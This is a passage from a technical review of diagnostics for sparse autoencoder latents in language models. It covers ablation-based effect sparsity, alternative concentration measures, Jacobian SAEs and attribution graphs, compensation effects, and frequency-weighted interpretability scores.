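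The average number of logits a latent changes may depend on firing frequency. If researchers pick tokens at random and ablate every latent active there, each latent counts toward the average in proportion to how often it fires. The average could then differ between two SAEs because of a few dense latents that each change many logits, even if the typical latent is the same in both. Also computing an average that weights every latent equally would reveal this.

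Gao and colleagues also compared layers, using SAEs with 32,768 latents and *k* = 32, and found sparser effects in later layers. This is expected even if the dictionaries are equally good, because a contribution removed near the end of the network has fewer layers in which to spread. In early experiments, SAEs for the last layer seemed to give worse results than those for layer 8. The measure is therefore suitable for comparing dictionaries at the same layer, but not for choosing a layer.

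Gao and colleagues' 2025 conference version has the same method and figures. Several later studies use single-latent ablation or measure the concentration of effects in other ways, and their results are relevant to how far to trust the measure. None of the studies discussed below recomputes the measure on another model, so the numbers still come from one layer-by-layer study of a small network.

### Size, probability and sign

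Because the scale cancels out of the ratio, a latent that changes a few logits by 4 gets the same value as one that changes them by 0.0004. Yet effect sizes vary widely. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) measured them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after an ablation. In nine SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the top 5% of 300 sampled latents accounted for 36–73% of the total effect. An unweighted average of effect sparsity therefore mostly describes latents whose removal makes little difference. For the weakest of these, rounding errors might push the value towards that of noise.

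Independence from scale is also an advantage when comparing rare and frequent latents. Frequent latents tend to have larger activations, so ablating them removes a longer vector. In one of Noël's dictionaries, the median length of the removed vector was 3.6 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.8 for the most frequent tenth. When Noël compared the rarest latents with similarly frequent ones from a random dictionary, their raw effects were smaller (a ratio of 0.68), but their effects per unit of removed length were larger (1.69). Both differences were statistically significant. Effect sparsity largely avoids this dependence on length, because for small ablations the pattern of logit changes stays about the same however long the removed vector is. It makes sense to report the size of the effect separately instead of building it into the measure.

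The measure also gives improbable tokens the same weight as probable ones. If the other logits stay the same, adding 4 to a token's logit raises its probability from 20% to 93%. The same addition raises a probability of one in a billion to about 55 in a billion, a change too small to matter in practice. Most of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary are implausible in any given context, so most entries in $\Delta$ belong to tokens the model would not produce with or without the latent.

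Using changes in probability instead of logits would remove these tokens, but the result would partly measure how predictable the text was. When a model is almost certain of the next token, only a few probabilities can change by a visible amount, so nearly any ablation would look sparse.

Finally, absolute values discard the sign of each change. A latent that promotes closing quotation marks and one that suppresses them can get the same values. The sign can't be assumed, since ablating an active latent made the model's top token more likely in 46% of Noël's measurements.

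### Effects that should be diffuse

Some useful computations change every logit. The confidence-regulating latents that Sun and colleagues found scale all the logits together. Subtracting the median does not remove this effect, because scaling changes large logits more than small ones. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes another example, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text, which are a sensible fallback when the model is unsure.

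A latent that did the same job would have a simple, well-understood function, but its effect would be spread across nearly all the logits. A high value is therefore a reason to check the shape of $\Delta$ before concluding that a latent is faulty. If the changes are roughly proportional to the original logits or to log token frequency, a single scaling factor explains most of them.

### The same latent in different contexts

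Each effect sparsity value describes one ablation at one token. Noël tested how well a single-token measurement represents a latent, again using KL divergence. The experiment used six SAEs for Gemma 2 2B that started from the same weights and differed in one training choice each, so each latent could be compared across all six. Noël measured 200 latents at six tokens each. The choice of token accounted for 67.4% of the variance in effect, while differences between latents accounted for 16.9%. Text position and activation strength explained almost none of the variation between tokens.

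This concerns the size of the effect, and nobody has shown that the effect's sparsity varies as much. Still, one ablation per latent is probably not enough to rank latents by effect sparsity. Averaging over many tokens is safer, and the spread is worth reporting too.

Noël warns mainly about the choice of tokens. Researchers usually ablate a latent at the token where it fires most strongly, so each SAE determines where its own latents are measured. Among six Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer, pairs of SAEs agreed on that token for only 30–48% of matched latents. Noël lists the study by Gao and colleagues among five that do not report the position of their ablations. But Gao and colleagues' procedure is less exposed to the problem than most, because it starts from a token and ablates whichever latents are active there, so two SAEs can be tested on the same tokens.

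Averaging cannot show whether a latent affects the *same* tokens each time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) tested this by ablating the same latents in up to 64 contexts and comparing the directions of the resulting logit changes. It used three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some latents had been selected for storing facts about which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 of these with enough data, only 25 changed the logits in one consistent direction. Of another 239 latents, which fired reliably in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, only three did.

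The strict criteria leave many latents unclassified, so these counts are not a precise measure of inconsistency. But the copying tasks show how a latent's effects can be sparse without being consistent. A latent that helps the model copy would promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Each ablation could have a very sparse effect, and the measure's average would be low, yet no fixed list of tokens would describe what the latent does. Computing the measure again on $\Delta$ averaged over many contexts would help distinguish this latent from one that always affects the same tokens. The value would stay low for a latent with fixed targets and rise for one whose targets change.

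### Choosing and paying for an ablation

Another way to ablate a latent is to set it to its average activation instead of zero, on the view that later layers usually receive something near the average and that zero may be unusual. For a rare latent, the average is close to zero, so the choice makes little difference. For a latent that fires on 40% of tokens with a typical activation of 5, the average is 2. Mean-ablation then reduces an activation of 5 by only 3, and it raises an activation of 1. It also changes tokens where the latent is inactive, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* points out. At a single active token, both methods move the model's activation vector along the same decoder direction, so effect sparsity should differ between them only to the extent that later layers respond nonlinearly.

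The choice of baseline can distort the measurement. Hoang and colleagues run the model twice on the SAE's reconstruction, once with the latent and once without it. If the first run used the original activation instead, the difference in logits would include the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error. That error is unrelated to the ablated latent and probably affects many logits, so it would make every latent's effects look more spread out. Subtracting the latent's contribution directly from the original activation also avoids this problem. The two valid methods can still give different results because the later layers receive different activations.

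The most practical limitation is the amount of computation. Each combination of latent and token needs its own run through the remaining layers, though all the latents at a token can share one unmodified run. Ablating each of 32,768 latents on ten tokens takes more than 300,000 runs, plus a search for tokens on which the rare latents fire. Each run produces $50{,}257 \times 16$, or about 800,000, logit differences. Hoang and colleagues avoid vectors of this size by using the activation just before the unembedding matrix $W_U$. They combine it with a small precomputed matrix to get the L2 norm of the logit changes. This method does not work for the L1 norm, which requires the absolute value of every change.

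### Entropy, Gini and kurtosis

The squared ratio of norms is one of several ways to summarise concentration. Let $p_i = |\Delta_i| / \lVert\Delta\rVert_1$ be each entry's share of the total absolute change, and let $N$ be the number of entries. The effective number of Gao and colleagues is then $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, a quantity known elsewhere as the participation ratio. An alternative is the exponential of the entropy,

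$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

which also equals $m$ when $m$ entries change equally. Hoang and colleagues use both formulas to count the dimensions that a latent's effects occupy, and note that the entropy version is more sensitive to long, faint tails.

The Gini index, familiar as a measure of income inequality, is 0 when all changes are equally large and close to 1 when one entry has nearly everything. With the absolute changes sorted from smallest to largest as $c_1, \dots, c_N$, it is

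$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_k}{\lVert c \rVert_1}\cdot\frac{N - k + \frac{1}{2}}{N}.$$

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) lists six properties that a measure of sparsity should have, and the Gini index is the only common measure with all six. The Hoyer measure, a rescaled L1/L2 ratio, comes second. It lacks only invariance under cloning, which requires that a vector joined to a copy of itself be as sparse as the original. The version used by Gao and colleagues has this property because cloning doubles both the squared ratio and the number of entries they divide it by.

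Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Subtracting 3 gives the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applies kurtosis to the direct effect of a neuron's weights on the logits, where a high value means the neuron acts strongly on a few tokens. The paper also uses skewness, whose sign indicates whether the neuron mainly promotes or suppresses those tokens.

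The examples from earlier show how much the choice matters.

| Changes | Squared L1/L2, as a share of entries | Entropy count, as a share of entries | Gini index | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 among ten logits | 18% | 19% | 0.83 | 2.1 |
| One of 4, and 49,999 of 0.01 | 24% | 96% | 0.01 | 29,000 |
| Gaussian noise | 64% | 75% | 0.41 | 0 |

The entropy count and the Gini index work less well than the L1/L2 ratio for the latent with one strong target and a faint background. Both score its effect as more diffuse than pure noise. The Gini index's sensitivity to small values is a drawback when there are 50,000 mostly irrelevant tokens, although it is usually an advantage. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites it as an advantage for measuring how changes to an image are distributed over its pixels.

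Kurtosis is useful for detecting a strongly affected logit, since taking fourth powers makes the contribution of small changes negligible, but it can fail to reflect moderate effects. Suppose that one logit changes by 10, another 200 change by 1 and the rest do not change. The L1/L2 ratio gives an effective number of 147 changed logits. Dividing $N$ by the kurtosis (without subtracting 3) gives a comparable count of about 9. Kurtosis also grows with vocabulary size, so its values are hard to compare between models.

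No single number works well for both cases. Reporting both the L1/L2 ratio and kurtosis would at least show when the two measures conflict, which usually means that the latent changes a few logits strongly and many others weakly. A plot of the sorted logit changes for a few latents would show this pattern more directly.

### Estimates without running the model

Multiplying the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix gives the latent's direct effect on every logit and takes much less compute than ablation. This is a form of the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's intermediate vectors as if they were its final ones. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) uses the 20 highest-scoring tokens to describe a latent's role. Any of the measures above can be applied to these scores for a whole dictionary, without any text. However, the scores leave out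 all the layers in between, as well as later tokens and the context.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared 23 measures of such scores, including entropy, the Gini index and the share of the total held by the top tokens. They chose a combination of three, under which a latent passed if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the entropy over its top 100 tokens was low. They then ablated 100 passing latents per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each with a failing latent that fired at the same token with a similar strength. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, the passing latent had a larger effect on the logit of its own top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for passing latents and at most 0.13 for failing ones.

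The direct effect therefore does predict some of what an ablation does. But Liu and Deng tested each latent on the text that activated it most and looked at only one logit, so a latent could pass their test and still change thousands of other logits. Comparing the direct estimate with the full measure of Gao and colleagues, latent by latent, would be easy and would show whether the direct estimate, which takes less compute, can replace the full measure.

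A latent's direct effect on the logits may not reflect its full effect. Noël compared the spread of each latent's direct effect with the KL divergence caused by ablating it in Gemma 2 2B. The rank correlation was 0.36 at layer 5 and 0.34 at layer 12, but only 0.03 at layer 19 and 0.15 at layer 24. One would expect higher correlations at the later layers, since fewer layers follow them, and Noël has no explanation for the drop. These correlations concern the size of effects, and it is unknown whether the concentration of a direct effect survives the later layers any better.

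Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added latents' decoder directions to the activations of four models to test whether statistics that take little compute could predict which latents would act consistently across contexts and cause few side effects. A combination of direct logit effects, dictionary geometry and patterns of joint firing predicted this better than firing frequency alone. The most useful statistic differed between models. Direct logit effects best predicted side effects in Pythia-70M, but the crowding of decoder directions mattered more in GPT-2 small, the model on which Gao and colleagues tested effect sparsity.

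## Effects on later activations and circuits

A latent may influence the logits, which are the model's final output, through several intermediate steps. For example, a latent that detects a plural subject might activate a latent for plural verbs one layer later, which then promotes "are", "were" and many other tokens. Ablating the first latent would change all of those logits, so the effect would look fairly diffuse even if the ablation changed only one latent in the next layer. Counting changed latents in that layer instead of changed logits would show that the effect there is sparse.

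Such counts also matter for circuits. A circuit is a graph that explains how a model produces some behaviour, often with latents as nodes and links that show how strongly one latent affects another. If 32 latents are active at each of two layers, there are 1,024 possible links between them at a single token. People can follow the graph only if most latents have few strong links. Ordinary training does not encourage this, because it fits each layer's dictionary separately.

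### Counting links

Let $u$ hold the latent activations at an earlier point in the model and $v$ those at a later point. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial u_j}.$$

Column *j* shows how a small increase in earlier latent *j* would change each later latent, and row *i* shows what later latent *i* depends on. With two TopK SAEs, researchers need only the $k \times k$ entries for latents that are active at the token. Suppose that three latents are active on each side, and that

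$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.300 & 0.002 & 0.001 \\ 0.004 & 0.250 & 0.003 \\ 0.002 & 0.200 & 0.005 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Jacobian entries are rarely exactly zero, so researchers count those whose absolute value exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.01, three of this Jacobian's nine entries count as links, or 33%. The first earlier latent affects one later latent, the second affects two and the third affects none.

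A threshold count depends on scale. If every entry were 0.1, the count would be nine, and dividing each entry by 20 would reduce it to zero without making the links any more concentrated. The squared L1/L2 ratio from the previous section does not change with scale, and it gives 3.1 effective links for the matrix above.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs to have sparse links. They worked with the MLPs of Pythia models, where an MLP is the layer of neurons in each block of the network. They trained one TopK SAE on the MLP's input $x$ and another on its output $y$, with the joint loss

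$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives two ordinary SAEs. Every decoder direction was constrained to length one. Otherwise, training could have lowered the penalty by enlarging the input activations and shrinking their decoder directions, without any substantive change.

A full Jacobian between two dictionaries of 32,000 latents has a billion entries per token. Farnik and colleagues computed only the entries for active latents, using

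$$J_{active} = W^{y}_{enc}\, W_2\, \mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(h)\big)\, W_1\, W^{x}_{dec},$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's weights, $\phi'(h)$ is the slope of each neuron's activation function, and the SAE matrices contain only the active latents. On Pythia-70M, training the pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE. The penalty therefore added only about six minutes to the cost of training two SAEs.

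With $\lambda$ at about 0.5 for Pythia-410M, the Jacobian was much sparser than with ordinary SAEs, and the language model's loss was only slightly higher when reconstructions replaced the activations. When $\lambda$ rose above 1 in the smaller models, every measure of quality declined, almost entirely because of the output SAE. In Pythia-410M, the median pair of latents had an average link strength of 0.0007, whereas one of the strongest links reached 0.4. The large entries mostly remained despite the penalty, so the Jacobian had become more concentrated rather than just smaller.

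Farnik and colleagues also trained SAEs on copies of the models with random weights. The Jacobians were sparser for the trained models with or without the penalty, and the penalty increased sparsity much more in the trained models. Sparse links therefore depend at least partly on something the model learned. This evidence is useful because automated interpretability scores can be about as high for random models as for trained ones. Without the penalty, however, the gap in sparsity between trained and random models was fairly small, so ordinary SAEs find little of this structure.

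*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark, found more modest gains. It ranks the links between two SAEs by importance, keeps only the *n* strongest, and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original. The score is the area under the curve of these measurements across many values of *n*, and lower is better. In a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian SAEs improved the total score by 8.5% over TopK SAEs. They did better at the two middle layers but worse at the first and last.

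The score includes reconstruction error, which explains part of the difference. Another version of the score measures only the effect of cutting links. At the third layer, the strongest penalty that Fillingham and colleagues tried reduced this version by 91%, but the full score became 2.6 times as high because the SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse. A report of Jacobian sparsity therefore needs to include the reconstruction loss.

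### Derivatives and ablations

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change in a latent's activation, whereas an ablation removes the latent's whole contribution. The two agree if later latents respond linearly. To test whether they do, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from the activations of input latents, where the median activation was 2.5. In Pythia-410M, the Jacobian entry predicted the size of the change in the output latent almost exactly for 97.7% of input-output pairs.

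Most of the exceptions had a derivative near zero but a large change. In these pairs, the output latent was close to a point where its activation jumps to zero, and subtracting 1 from the input pushed it past that point. The sample contained only output latents that were already active, so it excluded latents that an ablation would switch on.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examined these jumps in TopK SAEs one layer apart. An attribution graph uses derivatives to predict how changing one latent would affect later ones, usually on the assumption that the same later latents stay active, which can fail with TopK. Li defines a latent's margin as how far its score (its value before selection) must move for the latent to enter or leave the top *k*.

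Suppose that *k* is 2 and that three latents have scores of 1.00, 0.62 and 0.60. If an ablation lowers the second score to 0.59, the third latent replaces the second in the top two, so the second activation falls from 0.62 to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 0.60. A standard attribution graph would miss almost all of this effect, because it would predict a fall of 0.03 in the second activation and no change in the third.

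Such swaps are common. In five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models, Li found that ablating one latent changed the next layer's selection in 74–89% of cases. Latents that entered or left accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. The 74–89% range is compatible with the 97.7% that Farnik and colleagues found, because Li counted ablations and they counted pairs of latents. For example, if each of 32 active latents independently had a 2% chance of dropping out, at least one would drop out in about half of all ablations.

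Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every latent's score and then selects again:

$$\hat{z}_{standard} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat{z}_{margin} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\big).$$

Here $p$ holds the scores, $z$ the activations, and $\widehat{\Delta p}$ the predicted changes in score, while $P$ keeps only the latents that were active before. For one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, this reduced the median error in predicting an ablation's effect on later latents from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is exact and 1 matches predicting no change. Running the model again was exact and took less than a third of the time on a fast GPU.

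Yet the margin graph was worse at predicting the model's behaviour. Li put the predicted activations back into the model and measured its preference for verbs that agree with their subjects. The average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph, 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one active latent replaces another, the reconstruction loses one direction and gains another, each with a magnitude of about the cutoff. The model's own activation changes less than this, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error offsets the difference. Li's test left out this change in the error.

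A count of changed latents therefore partly measures the SAE's cutoff. In a comparable pair of ReLU SAEs, whose activations don't jump at the cutoff, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the squared change. For TopK SAEs, it would make sense to report changes in both the scores before selection and the final activations.

Narrow misses also make circuits harder to compare between training runs, because a latent can just pass the cutoff in one run and just miss it in another. Li rewrote one SAE pair's attribution graph in terms of latents from a pair trained with a different seed, and recovered 85% of the squared strength of its links. The figure fell to 47% when the second graph included only its own active latents. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop.

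How an SAE distributes its active latents also affects the resulting circuits. Zhuo and colleagues selected 360 active latents per token across all 36 layers of their transcoder, instead of ten in each layer. On average, the number rose to 14.4 at layer 16 and fell to 0.9 at the last layer. The resulting circuits were more complete, in that latents accounted for more of the computation and reconstruction error accounted for less. But the number of nodes at a given layer depends on the selection rule as well as the model.

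### When other components compensate

Ablation can also understate what a latent does. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that directly adds 0.5 to a token's logit. If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measures the total compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers.

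It is tempting to conclude that later components switch on in response to the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a simpler explanation. They had four language models judge whether statements were true, and gradually changed the signal in the one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect. The contribution of a later component $r$ followed

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

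where $\lambda$ is 1 in the unmodified model, 0 when the true-or-false signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. For 52 of them the slope was negative, which means that they worked against the original signal even before any intervention. Removing the signal also removed their opposition.

A derivative taken through all the later layers includes the opposing components, so this kind of compensation doesn't make derivatives and ablations disagree. Only an estimate of the direct effect leaves those components out. However, the relationship was linear only for signals within the natural range, and Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons and attention components, not SAE latents. They also point out that setting an activation to zero removes a different amount of signal on each prompt, so two zero-ablations may differ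 in strength.

Redundancy is harder to detect. Suppose that a later latent reaches full strength if either of two earlier latents is active. When both are active, removing one changes nothing and the later latent's derivative with respect to each is zero, although removing both would switch it off. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports redundancy in transformers that sort sequences. Removing certain components one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1% each on average, but removing them together reduced it by 43.8%. Unlike in the hypothetical example, their gradients were large, so the derivatives and single ablations disagreed.

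SAEs can create similar redundancy by splitting one feature among several latents. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a chatbot's personas, avoids single-latent ablation partly for this reason and partly because a model can recover the same information from another token. Redundancy could even improve a threshold count, because latents that share a feature each have weaker links, and fewer of those links pass the threshold. When a latent seems to have almost no effect, ablating it together with similar latents is a sensible check.

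### Choosing latents by their effect

Downstream effects can also determine which latents fire in the first place. Olmo and colleagues changed the TopK rule so that it ranks latents by

$$z_i\big(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}|\big),$$

where $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation. The second term estimates how much removing the latent would change the loss. They set $\beta$ to 100,000, which sounds extreme, but typical values of $|d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}|$ were only 0.00002 to 0.00003. The estimated effect therefore counted for two to three times as much as the activation alone. The SAE still trained only to reconstruct activations.

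At an L0 of 32 in GPT-2 small, the gradient-aware SAE had fewer latents with firing frequencies above 1% than an ordinary TopK SAE, but more above 10%. Its median frequency was 0.24%, compared with 0.43% for TopK. Olmo and colleagues take the lower median to mean that the typical latent is more specific. But firing frequencies sum to L0, so part of the difference arises because the additional dense latents leave fewer activations for the rest.

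Choosing latents for their effect on the loss increases the number of dense latents, which fits the view that some directions matter on a large share of tokens. If dense latents were only noise, this selection should reduce their number. The increase is not proof, because the gradient is a local estimate and also depends on which token comes next, so whether a latent fires depends partly on text that the language model has not yet read.

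Adding a selected latent's decoder direction to the activations raised the probability of its associated tokens more than five times as much, on average, as doing the same with a TopK latent, and it raised the probability of other tokens less. Most of the gain came from fewer latents with almost no effect, while the most effective latents in the two SAEs were about equally strong. Three raters who didn't know which SAE each latent came from found the two kinds similarly interpretable.

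A later method applies the same idea to the activations before they enter the SAE. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) averaged the Jacobian from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B to its last layer and kept the 1,536 most influential of 2,304 directions. This made concepts easier to identify from a few coordinates of the raw activations. For the new type of SAE they trained, it helped slightly, and only when they used very few latents.

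### Short circuits and explainable latents

Sparser links leave fewer connections to describe, but the latents at either end can be as hard to explain as before. Farnik and colleagues' Jacobian SAEs had much sparser links than ordinary SAEs, yet their automated interpretability scores were very similar. Fillingham and colleagues found the same with Staircase SAEs, in which later layers reuse latents from earlier ones. In GPT-2 small, Staircase SAEs improved link sparsity by 39% relative to the number of possible links. In a blind comparison, human judges preferred the TopK latent 348 times and the Staircase latent 342 times, and had no preference 310 times.

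A link can be hard to explain even when both latents are easy to interpret. One of the strongest links in Pythia-410M joins two latents that both fire just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't". The link shows that the MLP's output depends on this input, but not what the MLP adds to it. Farnik and colleagues consider interpreting such pairs an unsolved problem.

A model that uses fewer active latents does not always have a smaller circuit. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compared standard GPT-2 small with a version further trained to resist small, harmful changes to its inputs. On a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence, the resistant model used 26% fewer latents. Elimadi then measured circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, and found that which model had the smaller circuit depended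 on how much of the behaviour the circuit had to recover. To recover 70%, the resistant model needed 1,000 links and the standard model needed 512. At 85% the two were equal, and at 95% the resistant model needed 2,000 links and the standard model needed 16,000.

Conversely, latents can be easy to explain even when we learn little about the model from their links. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 open transcoders and found that many latents closely matched a single neuron. These latents accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and that of the MLP it imitates. The other latents generally did not match the MLP's Jacobian, though many had clear meanings. For example, the researchers looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. For 76% of phrases, the best transcoder latent fired on the right phrase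 in its strongest example, while the best neuron almost never did. A circuit built from such latents could be short and have a clear label at every node, yet follow steps that the MLP does not perform.

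## Comparing the diagnostics with interpretability scores

Researchers can directly test whether a diagnostic predicts interpretability within one dictionary. They measure each latent's firing frequency or effect sparsity, score how interpretable each latent is, sort the latents into bins by the diagnostic, and compare the bins' average scores. They can also compare whole dictionaries by plotting each SAE's average interpretability score against, for example, its share of dense latents.

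Comparing latents within an SAE and comparing averages across SAEs can give different results. Dense latents might score worst within every SAE, while the SAEs with the largest number of dense latents might still have the best average scores, because the setting that produced those latents also improved the others. Someone deciding which latents of a finished SAE to trust needs the comparison within that SAE, while someone choosing between SAEs needs the comparison across them.

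Finding no relationship between a diagnostic and interpretability scores also means little unless the judge can do the task. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test of the judge on 20 latents that each respond to one amino acid. The judge found the intruder in 17% of trials when limited to 16 output tokens, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and in 97% when limited to 512. With the 16-token limit, every diagnostic would have looked unrelated to interpretability.

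### Latents that never get a score

Standard scoring skips latents that fire too rarely to give the judge enough examples. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEBench's procedure. For each latent, SAEBench collects 29 excerpts of 21 tokens each: 12 around the strongest activations, 7 drawn in proportion to activation, and 10 at random. Fifteen of the 19 activating excerpts are used to write the explanation. The judge then predicts which of the other 14 excerpts, 4 activating and 10 random, make the latent fire.

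A common cutoff is 15 firings in 2 million tokens, or 7.5 per million. The same count is a looser limit in a larger sample. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scored SAEs for diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. It drew its examples from 5 million tokens, and 15 firings in a sample of that size would be 3 per million.

The rule can remove a large part of a dictionary. With 131,072 latents and an L0 of 32, the average latent fires 488 times in 2 million tokens. If the log frequencies are Gaussian with a standard deviation of one unit, as in the earlier illustration, the median latent fires about 35 times, and 36% of latents fall below the cutoff. Those latents produce 0.4% of the firings, so skipping them hardly affects an average over firings, but it could greatly change an average over latents.

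Average interpretability scores usually exclude dead latents. Suppose that one SAE has 1% dead latents and another has 65%, and that the live latents in both score 0.85 on average. Both SAEs would then have an average score of 0.85, whereas counting dead latents as zero would give 0.84 and 0.30. Neither convention is wrong, but a published average that excludes dead latents cannot show whether they make a dictionary less interpretable.

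The main evidence on ultra-rare latents is still the informal inspection by Bricken and colleagues, who found almost none of them interpretable. If very dense latents are also hard to interpret, then scores rise and then fall as firing frequency increases, with the best latents in the middle. Someone who saw only the scored latents, which exclude the ultra-rare ones, would see just the fall and conclude that rarer is always better.

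Latents just above the cutoff may instead score too high. Firings cluster, so all 15 may come from a single document, such as an article about a chess tournament. An explanation that mentions chess tournaments would then pass a test on other excerpts from that document, even if the latent responds to something narrower. In their study of a radiology model, Bouzid and colleagues guarded against this by splitting the data by patient, so that no patient's excerpts were used for both explaining and testing.

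### Weighting by frequency

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the usual average also gives the wrong weight to latents at the other end of the histogram. Each latent counts once, however often it fires, so removing an uninterpretable latent that fires on a third of tokens improves the average no more than removing one that fires once in a million. They recommend reporting a second average next to the first:

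$$\bar{s}_{freq} = \frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i} = \frac{1}{L_0}\sum_i f_i s_i,$$

where $f_i$ is a latent's frequency and $s_i$ its score. It is the expected score of a firing picked at random.

Take a dictionary of 1,000 latents in which 990 have a frequency of 0.001 and a score of 0.9, and ten have a frequency of 0.3 and a score of 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.89. The rare latents have a combined frequency of 0.99 and the dense ones 3, so the weighted average is

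$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.9 + 3 \times 0.2}{3.99} \approx 0.37.$$

Someone who looked up the active latents on a typical token would mostly see the ten bad ones, so 0.37 is a better summary of what they would see than 0.89.

Smith and colleagues also describe an extreme case, in which an SAE uses most of its latents to detect particular two-word phrases and reconstructs everything else with as many uninterpretable latents as the activation has dimensions. With 131,072 latents and 2,304 dimensions, the uninterpretable latents would make up 1.8% of the dictionary. If the phrase latents scored 0.9 and the others scored zero, the ordinary average would be 0.88, although the SAE would explain almost nothing about the model.

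The weighted average has its own weakness because it depends mainly on a few latents. A standard formula for the effective number of items in a weighted average, $(\sum f_i)^2 / \sum f_i^2$, gives about 18 for the 1,000 latents above. Errors in the scores of the ten dense latents would therefore pass almost directly into the average.

Random sampling makes this worse. By default, SAEBench scores 1,000 latents chosen at random. If 78 of a dictionary's 131,072 latents are dense, a sample of that size has a 55% chance of containing none of them, and a weighted average would jump whenever one was included. It is safer to score every dense latent, or to sample latents in proportion to their firing frequency and take an ordinary average, which has the same expected value as the weighted one.

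The weights also depend on the text used for measurement. Smith and colleagues point out that latents common in chat counted for more when they measured on chat data. Weighted scores from chat transcripts and web text are therefore not comparable, even for the same SAE.

### Scores as frequency rises

The same notes contain the clearest evidence that frequent latents are harder to explain. Smith and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A judge read an explanation of each latent and estimated the latent's peak activation in each excerpt. The score was the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values. The unweighted average scores showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher at some sparsity levels. When latents were weighted by how often they fired, nearly all the SAEs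 scored lower as L0 increased.

Scores could have declined between dictionaries because the latents became harder to explain, or because the weight moved towards frequent latents that were always hard to explain. Smith and colleagues therefore also compared latents within dictionaries, averaging the scores at different quantiles of frequency for two kinds of JumpReLU SAE. Scores fell as frequency rose at every sparsity level. If each quantile bin held the same number of latents, the dense latents alone cannot have produced this trend, because they are far too small a share of a dictionary this wide.

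The trend had exceptions. Smith and colleagues trained one of the two kinds of SAE with a penalty on frequent latents, and these SAEs kept some latents that were both frequent and interpretable at all sparsity levels. The weighted average for these SAEs rose with L0 beyond a certain point, and Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for the rise.

Bouzid and colleagues found no correlation between firing frequency and detection score in their radiology SAE. They scored 16,299 of its 16,384 latents using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Some of the highest-scoring latents were rare. One for an elevated hemidiaphragm fired on only 159 of 500,000 tokens and scored 0.97. The most frequent latents scored poorly. One fired on 99.3% of tokens and scored 0.40. Another, with a description about detailed comparison with earlier images, fired on 86.8% and scored 0.67.

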